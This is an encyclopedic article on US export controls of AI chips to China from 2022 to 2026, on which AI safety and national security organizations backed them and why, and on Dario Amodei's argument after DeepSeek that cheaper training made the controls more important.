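# AI safety organizations' support for chip export controls, and the charge that it is hawkish

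## Chip export controls and why AI safety groups took a side

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a good or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. The policy aims to slow Chinese AI development, especially for military purposes, and to let American companies keep their lead, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

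Members of Congress who favour a hard line on China support chip export controls. Less predictably, so do AI safety organizations, meaning companies, institutes and campaign groups that say reducing severe risks from advanced AI is a main purpose. The most prominent is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Critics, some of whom share the worry about AI, call this advocacy hawkish, meaning that it favours pressure and superiority over accommodation with a rival state. Some add that it suits Anthropic's business. Judging the dispute requires knowing what the chips do, who makes them, and what Washington has forbidden, which has changed several times.

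### What the chips do and who makes them

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer trains it by feeding it fragments of text called tokens, checking how well it predicts the next one, and nudging the parameters towards a better guess. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

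6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would take about 2,850 years to complete the training run, while ten thousand chips working as a single machine would take three and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares a cluster of that size to those used to train the GPT-4 generation of models, and puts the systems that American laboratories now run at more than 100,000 chips. Running a finished model takes less work per token than training it, but a popular service answers millions of people at once, so demand for chips continues after training.

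This processing power, or compute, is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Customs officers can seize chips and inspectors can count them, whereas researchers can copy code in seconds and carry ideas across borders in their heads. Very few companies can make good chips. Nvidia, based in California, dominates the design of AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Both rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has no competitor for the most advanced machines, and buys other equipment and materials from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. The whole supply chain uses American technology, so the US government claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with it. Under this policy, called the foreign direct product rule, a US licence can govern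 the shipment of a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia.

People worried about AI risk took an early interest in the chip supply chain because governments could use control over chips to slow, inspect or cap the development of dangerous systems.

### How a licence works, and what it can cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the chip export controls. It publishes technical thresholds, and a seller whose chip exceeds them must check where the chip is going, who will use it and for what. If the answers trigger a licence requirement, the seller must apply for a licence and wait for a decision. The rules still apply after the sale, so a reseller who moves the chip to another country, or transfers it to a new owner in the same country, may also need a licence.

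Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a license application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application and can approve as many as it likes. A government can therefore open a market by changing the review standard, without removing any chips from the control list. China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' category for countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS also keeps an Entity List, a blacklist of particular foreign companies and institutions.

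A licence requirement can apply to four different things, and people who argue about "the controls" do not always mean the same one.

Chip controls restrict sales of finished chips, but buyers evade them by smuggling or using front companies. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites TSMC-made chips that reached Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and says they got there through shell companies and intermediary design firms.

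Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly. They leave China's present stock of chips alone and limit how many it can make in later years. They also depend on American allies. The Netherlands widened its own restrictions on ASML's machines in April 2025, but the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2026) notes in *A Strategy of Extraction* that nearly 30 per cent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. She asks why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep giving up that trade while the United States sells exemptions from its own rules. Someone can consistently favour selling China chips and withholding the tools, because chip sales reduce the demand for Chinese-made chips and tool controls reduce the supply.

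Rented computing is harder to restrict. A Chinese developer can send its data over the internet to chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the old guidance.

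The last item is model weights, the model's trained parameters. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can run the model without paying to train it. Controlling weights only makes sense when the developer keeps them secret, since the weights of open-weight models are already published.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls in October 2022, covering advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the administration changed the thresholds to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed another, weaker chip, the H20.

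The 2023 revision also barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting them counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, importing far more than their economies would suggest, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

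In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to deal with all such routes at once through the diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) explains. The United States and 18 other countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, were in the top tier and could buy chips more or less freely. About two dozen, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and remained under existing bans. The middle tier held about 150 countries.

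The rule allocated each middle-tier country around 50,000 H100-equivalent chips, according to CSIS. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the allocation, and data centres that accepted strict security requirements could obtain more. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a general authorization to build abroad, provided they kept no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. The rule also placed the first US control on the weights of closed frontier models.

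Brookings objected that the caps would drive the middle-tier countries to build computing industries without American suppliers and with closer ties to China. CSIS was more sympathetic to the aim but doubted that BIS could track so many chips. Anthropic filed comments in support. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and put nothing in its place for a year and a half. According to a 2026 policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which favours tighter controls, the Commerce Department later acknowledged that the suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

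### The H20 and the H200

The new administration reversed itself on the H20 within months. It stopped exports of the chip to China in April 2025. In July it promised licences, according to Share Price Target's *US licenses Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) to export chips to China*, and in August it began to issue them. In return, the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue; Bauerle Danzman reports that President Trump had first asked for 20. By then Beijing had objections too. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state-funded data centres were not allowed to use foreign AI chips.

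On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with roughly six times the performance of the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Each H200 would pass through the United States, where it would be inspected and the government would collect 25 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes an internal debate in which officials apparently concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its drive to make its own without giving away the American lead.

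In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists three conditions. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Alibaba and ByteDance contributed to the comments Nvidia gave the US government on the government's planned conditions, according to a congressional summary of testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their edits.

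By mid-May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any because the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

The size of the approvals became public only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export control law to release normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and Commerce had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US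 Tech Policy Roundup*, date the count to 11 May and note that none of the approved chips had shipped as of that month. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The 879,000 chips would fill eight or nine clusters of the size that American laboratories run, but the figure counts approvals, not deliveries. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, together about 2 per cent of what Commerce had approved by May. China's planning commission was vetting every purchase. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive said that the company would stop selling the chip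 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Two days later a new Commerce rule took effect. A licence is now needed to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review and exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media. It also adds a separate licence requirement for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this separate requirement if the seller reports the shipments.

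"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

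BIS maintains that this kind of renting has been illegal since 2023, a claim National Law Review openly disbelieves. Either way, the rule had a quick commercial effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including the control it had introduced on model weights. At the start of December 2026, US rules cover chips, chipmaking tools and large-scale renting, but no longer include that specific control on weights. Congress is considering bills that would write stricter chip limits into law.

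### Whether denying chips lowers the risk

People who fear advanced AI can agree on every fact above and still disagree about whether restricting chip exports to China makes a catastrophe less likely.

Those who think export controls make AI safer point to China's shortage of chips. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the Chinese lab's founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. If that is roughly right, the number of Chinese developers who can work at the frontier still depends on imported chips. Blocking those imports would leave fewer companies able to build the most dangerous systems and give the leading companies time they could spend on safety.

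Opponents argue that the time gained by denying China chips isn't worth the consequences. They say the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a captive home market. Bauerle Danzman treats that possibility as one side of a legitimate debate, while Nvidia, which has sales at stake, asserts it as fact. Once China can supply itself, Washington can no longer use access to chips as leverage. CSIS supports the controls but calls them "speed bumps" and warns that the time they provide is limited. A government that believes its rival is trying to hold it down also has less reason to agree with that rival on limits to AI, and such an agreement may matter most for safety.

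The H200 episode settles little, because Beijing rationed the chips that Washington had offered, so nobody saw how freer sales would affect China's own industry. People who share the safety groups' fears about AI disagree about whether the time gained through export controls would help safety more than the resulting loss of trust would hurt it.

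## Which AI safety organizations support controls, and how far

The organizations that did most to bring about chip controls were mostly national security think tanks, not AI safety organizations, though their staff mixed with the small circle of people who fear a catastrophe from AI. AI safety organizations are more divided. Some want to keep advanced chips out of China, while others want China to join a treaty that would also bind American companies.

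Whether a group counts as an AI safety organization depends on its declared purpose, not on its staff, friends or donors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the protest movement PauseAI clearly qualify. So do Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, although the first lobbies on many AI questions and the second also works on nuclear weapons. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does not qualify, because it studies AI as one of several technologies that affect national security. RAND does not qualify either, having advised the US government on defence since the 1940s.

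### Groups that exist to reduce AI risk

IAPS bases its argument on estimates of how much computing power Chinese laboratories would gain from chip exports. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that Nvidia could sell China at most 890,000 H200s under the January 2026 rule. It projects that selling that many would raise China's total processing power to at least three and a half times the level otherwise expected in 2026. The gain for running finished models would be larger, because the H200 has a great deal of fast memory. The Commerce Department had approved almost that many Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but too few have arrived to produce the projected increase.

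The brief concludes that the sales would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI and that nobody could feasibly keep the chips from military users. A defence think tank could have reached the same conclusions. IAPS's purpose is AI safety, but it takes a further argument to show that stronger Chinese laboratories would make the world less safe.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had different reasons for supporting chip controls. In March 2025 he published a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They wanted governments to guard AI chips much as they guard fissile material, by knowing where the chips are, licensing their movement and stopping smugglers. Their main aim was to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. For China they proposed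 deterrence, in which each power could sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance, and they warned against an American crash programme to achieve dominance first. Two months earlier, though, Wang had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War," as Transformer reported in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied in 2025 for the GAIN AI Act, a bill to require chip companies to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries. This is milder than a ban, and the bill's stated purpose was to secure American supply. In its best-known document, an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for oversight of large pools of computing power. The letter included no request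 about exports, so it doesn't show which side the institute takes in the argument over China.

MIRI and PauseAI want limits that apply to the United States as well. In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty, with the United States and China as its leading members, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 36 times that many. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to submit it to monitoring. PauseAI also campaigns for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems. Both groups fear that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods, American or Chinese, will lose control of it. On that view, a chip lead does little good by itself, because the leader can cause the disaster. Neither proposal is an endorsement of one-sided American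 controls on China.

People who defend chip controls as a safety measure may still want much less than Washington has done. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay by someone who works on the controls, bases its case on proliferation, arguing that the risk is lower when fewer people control powerful AI. It concedes that this leaves open who those people should be, and that American researchers tend to assume the answer. It also doubts that safety yet requires holding back Chinese frontier models, and suggests that the United States stop chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power freely, with monitoring for dangerous work. The November 2026 rule instead requires a licence for large-scale renting, so someone who agrees with the essay would have reason to support the chip controls but oppose that rule.

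The essay also divides the supporters by motive. Some care only about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. China hawks see China as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists want to shield American business. The author admits to being somewhere in between. Readers can therefore infer little about a group's motive from its support for controls.

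### What CSET recommended before 2022

CSET took an interest in export controls from the start. In a letter of 10 January 2019, CSET (2019) told the Commerce Department, which was considering controls on AI and other emerging technologies, that losing democracies' lead in AI would create substantial risks to national and global security. A CSET brief, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), repeated the point a year later and stressed that such controls require a careful balancing of interests. In presenting the brief, CSET warned of import substitution, in which a country learns to make what it used to buy. That would erode the supply-chain advantage that the controls exist to protect.

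CSET came to favour restricting China's ability to make chips more than its ability to buy them. In September 2020 Jason Matheny, its founding director, urged the House Budget Committee to pursue multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021, recommended limiting China's access to the inputs of chip production so that China would keep depending on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. China can depend on them only if it can still buy some chips, so the brief is closer to withholding tools while continuing to sell chips than to the broad chip ban that followed.

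In one sentence of the brief, CSET argued that if the United States and allied democracies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that the technologies built on them are developed "safely and ethically" and benefit the world. The brief's more immediate concerns were supply-chain security and Chinese state subsidies.

CSET also documented the Chinese military's purchases of American AI chips. Its paper *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and identified 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. The military's open purchases were therefore very small. A hundred chips cannot train a frontier model, and on their own they would hardly justify a rule that covers every buyer in China.

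### From CSET to the White House

A WIRED report, summarised by Transformer, traces the key work on the 2022 controls to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them, Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired. Transformer also names Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

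The commission gave the idea official backing. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady records its recommendation that the United States use export controls, alone and with other countries, to protect particular hardware advantages, especially in chipmaking equipment. These controls were part of a programme for military competition. According to Transformer, the commission's 2021 report also called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies.

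Buchanan gives an insider's account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. His conviction dates from 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve regularly as developers train them with more compute. He singles out a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic. In the summer of 2020 Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington was neglecting computing power, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations." He entered the White House in 2021 with a handful of colleagues who agreed, including Chhabra and Saif Khan, a former CSET researcher. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave them room to work while most of the government was busy with covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

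They still had to win over other departments. Biden's staff spent two years preparing, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), knowing they would have to force allies to comply and that Nvidia might lose sales. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. Buchanan recalls a meeting in which someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on the theory and reminded him that the others were there to deal with the practice.

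He got less than he wanted. The administration asserted American authority over foreign-made products to control chips, and blocked chip sales directly, but it negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking tools. Buchanan's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, cites a chart in which exports of these tools to China doubled after the controls began. The administration was therefore less strict about the tools, which CSET had put first, than about chips. CSET alumni joined the administration and brought a way of thinking about compute, but the administration did not simply enact CSET's published proposals.

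### Military concern and concern about AI

The official reasons for the rule were military and humanitarian. Its text, quoted in *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips*, cites faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous military systems, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and the surveillance of citizens without regard for their rights. The passage presents AI as a means to those ends and does not mention an AI system escaping its developers' control.

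In September 2022 Sullivan had added a broader aim, saying that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in certain technologies but would seek "as large of a lead as possible". CSET highlighted that phrase when it explained the new rules. It also said the rules reached far beyond China's military because earlier controls had not kept powerful chips from the military, and because China's government promotes the sharing of technology between civilian companies and the armed forces under a strategy called military-civil fusion.

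Chhabra has since suggested that the public case for the controls left out much of the thinking behind them. He was in charge of national security policy at Anthropic when he recorded ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025. He said that language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that people found it easiest to understand that chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. That was true, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Buchanan defends the official case more firmly, saying that everything in it was true and that the controls make sense without any belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The two accounts are compatible, but both men are defending their own policy three years later, and Chhabra's employer campaigns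 for more export controls.

Officials were evidently thinking about powerful AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but that doesn't show what worried them about it. Chhabra's reason is that the Chinese military will use whatever AI Chinese companies can build, and that China is preparing for a possible war with the United States. Transformer says concern about AGI partly drove the controls, but it describes that concern as a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It also says key officials became more preoccupied with the prospect after ChatGPT's release, when the first controls were already in force.

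The evidence for a safety motive is mostly biographical. It includes Matheny's time in Oxford and *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the tools the US government could use to shape AI, published by a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute. Khan co-wrote it, and its acknowledgements include Matheny and Carrick Flynn, who wrote CSET's 2020 brief. People who feared an AI catastrophe and people who worked on chip policy were therefore reading one another's drafts in the year before the controls.

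The AI safety community probably influenced this group, which may explain why the group saw the importance of compute sooner than most of Washington did. But having read the same work does not establish that anyone chose the controls to prevent an AI accident. The 2022 policy is better described as a national security measure based on a forecast about AI that the safety community had reached early.

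### Think tanks with broader purposes

By 2025, calling for export controls did not imply any particular view about AI risk. The Trump administration had invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, due by 15 March that year. Respondents included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, CSET and the lobby group Business Roundtable, and Just Security lists export controls among the themes on which the submissions converged.

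CSET asked for coordination with allies to reduce China's access to AI components and, consistent with its earlier caution, for rigorous evaluation of whether the controls work. It listed these requests under competition with China. Its proposals on AI risk, such as accident reporting and safeguards against biological weapons, were in a different part of the submission, so CSET evidently did not present export controls as a way to prevent AI accidents.

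It is easier to show that RAND has been involved in chip controls than that it holds a single position on them. Matheny became its president in July 2022, three months before the first controls. Transformer notes that Amodei credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which allied democracies build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. In January 2025 Lennart Heim, then a RAND researcher, published an analysis of how the diffusion rule might keep the world's largest AI computing clusters within an American-led system. Silicon Ranch lists RAND and the US government among the institutions working on controls, and says that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI lead on engagement with China. It presents this division of labour as useful, since Chinese counterparts can more easily trust people who have nothing to do with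 the controls.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is harder to classify as an AI safety organization. It has a multi-year project on the national security risks and opportunities of AI, but *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025) describes CNAS as an organization that develops national security solutions. By its own account, then, reducing AI risk is part of its work but not a main purpose.

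Some of its arguments nonetheless resemble those of a safety group. In October 2023 a commentary from CNAS (2023) called the existing controls too blunt, because they stopped harmless commercial buyers along with dangerous ones, and too leaky to rely on. It warned that broad restrictions could weaken American companies' hold on the market and so erode "a key lever for AI governance". The aim is to keep the supply chain governable over the long run, which a maximal ban could prevent.

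Later CNAS work focuses on enforcement. In July CNAS (2025) recommended strengthening the controls through stricter enforcement, technical measures and work with allies, to stop China from using American and allied computing power for military or strategic advantage. Two months later CNAS (2025) argued that what was missing was consistent execution of existing rules, and proposed placing intelligence specialists alongside Bureau of Industry and Security staff. When the H200 sales were approved, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) described the chip as significantly better than anything China could obtain at home.

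The Institute for Progress falls outside the definition more clearly, since it exists to speed up scientific and industrial progress. In a December 2025 analysis, it warned that H200 sales would shrink the American advantage in computing power. Someone could reach that conclusion while wanting AI to advance as fast as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what PauseAI wants.

### Humans First

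Humans First meets the definition but fits awkwardly among the older safety groups. Its president, Amy Kremer, is a long-standing Trump supporter who complains that a ham sandwich sold on a New York street corner is more regulated than AI. In 2026 the group organised a letter asking Trump to require government testing of new AI models before release, as The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* (2026) reports. Dozens of mostly conservative activists signed it, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who has called AI the most dangerous technology in human history. Trump instead chose a voluntary scheme under which developers share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release.

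*Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes Humans First as a conservative-led campaign for stronger AI guardrails. On 16 October 2026 the group published an "America First AI Policy" platform. The compulsory testing it demands is a recognisable safety measure and would burden American companies first.

The rest of the platform is harder to attribute to fear of AI. Visa restrictions might protect American laboratories from spies, but the movement wanted less immigration long before it took an interest in AI. Humans First is an AI safety organization that supports export controls, but its support is not evidence that worry about AI leads people to support controls, because its members had nationalist reasons to want them anyway.

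The table gives one position for each group and shows where a group's document contains an analysis or a finding instead of a request.

| Organization | Meets the definition? | Measure | Reason | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Yes | Finding against large H200 sales to China | Stronger Chinese frontier AI; military use that nobody can police | 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety (its director's paper) | Yes | Track and license AI chips | Keep them from terrorists and rogue actors | March 2025 |
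| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | GAIN AI Act: American buyers first | Supply of chips to American buyers | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Oversight of large pools of compute; no export measure in the letter | Risks from systems beyond GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| MIRI | Yes | Treaty with China that caps training and monitors chips | Loss of control, whoever builds the system | November 2025 |
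| PauseAI | Yes | Treaty to halt training of the most powerful systems | Loss of control, whoever builds the system | Since 2023 |
| Humans First, in Gold | Yes | Export controls, with visa restrictions and AI guardrails | "America First" policy | 16 October 2026 |
| CSET | No | Controls coordinated with allies, and evaluation of their effect | Competition with China | March 2025 |
| RAND (Heim's paper) | No | Analysis of the diffusion rule | Keep the largest clusters in an American-led system | January 2025 |
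| CNAS | No | Stricter enforcement, technical measures, work with allies | Deny China military and strategic advantage | July 2025 |
| Institute for Progress | No | Analysis warning against H200 sales | Preserve the American advantage in compute | December 2025 |

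## What Anthropic argued and asked for after DeepSeek

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his case for chip controls in January 2025, in response to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It had released V3 at the end of December and R1 about a month later. V3 came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek's paper put the cost of training it at about $6 million. R1 caught the public's attention, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. DeepSeek's strong results at low cost suggested that the controls might have failed, or that chips might no longer matter much.

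On 29 January, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had followed an existing trend in costs and that its releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He focused on national power and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. He added a safety argument only a week later, when an interviewer asked for one.

### Why spending rises while costs fall

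Amodei begins with the scaling laws, which he illustrates with made-up numbers. A $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. In practice, he suggests, a tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Amodei calls the saving a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of two, the model that solves 40 per cent of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the price of every other model on the curve also halves. He says laboratories often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone were cutting costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the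 total, including better hardware, was a factor of about 4 a year.

Amodei says that when training gets cheaper, companies spend more on it, because a smarter model is worth so much that they put the whole saving into building one. People tend to expect companies to buy fewer chips instead.

Amodei's third pattern is that developers sometimes change what they scale up. Until 2023 it was mostly pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning its way to correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Spending on this stage was still so small that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore catch up cheaply for a while. He expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending to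 hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

Amodei explained R1 as an example of that third pattern. DeepSeek took V3, added the second stage and roughly reproduced what OpenAI had already done with its o1 model, probably at little cost. He thought V3 was more impressive and credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances, including in managing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results as a model works through a text, and in "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token.

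In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader found it strange that Amodei had left out R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The omission weakens Amodei's dismissal of R1 as engineering, but not his argument about cost, which concerns V3.

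For that argument he compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model. He gave no exact figure for Sonnet but said it cost "a few $10M's to train". People who contrasted DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions spent by American companies were comparing the cost of one training run with whole research budgets. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

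He then asked how much less would have been normal. At a fourfold fall each year, costs drop by a factor of 4^0.75 ≈ 2.8 in nine months and by 4 in twelve, which is where he gets his "3-4x". He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, meaning that an American laboratory could have matched it with half the compute. He took the higher figure for the fall in costs and multiplied:

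4 × 2 = 8.

A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicted $3.75 million for V3, less than DeepSeek's $6 million. If Sonnet cost $48 million, DeepSeek's figure matched the trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei's result depends heavily on his inputs. The two training runs were only about seven to ten months apart, so the trend predicts that costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling for V3's lower quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 should have cost between $4.7 million and $6.7 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 should have cost between $7.9 million and $11.1 million, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend by less than a factor of two. The quality adjustment is Amodei's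 own estimate, which he calls generous to DeepSeek, and without it V3 would compare even better with the trend.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost, the fourfold rate is a guess, and Amodei notes that nobody can verify how many tokens DeepSeek used. He also runs a competitor to DeepSeek. But none of these doubts makes V3 a tenfold or hundredfold break with the past, the claim that had alarmed investors. Prices had fallen this fast before. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost customers about a tenth as much to use.

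DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, though Amodei could not confirm this. He put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the big American laboratories had two to three times as many. He considered it new and geopolitically significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

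### Why cheaper training raised the stakes on chips

Suppose a laboratory's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is the work its chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Amodei expected laboratories in both countries to adopt DeepSeek's improvements soon, which would raise efficiency for everyone. The ratio between the two sides' effective compute would then equal the ratio between the work their chips can do. On his illustrative curve, a laboratory with ten times the chips stays 20 points ahead however efficient training becomes.

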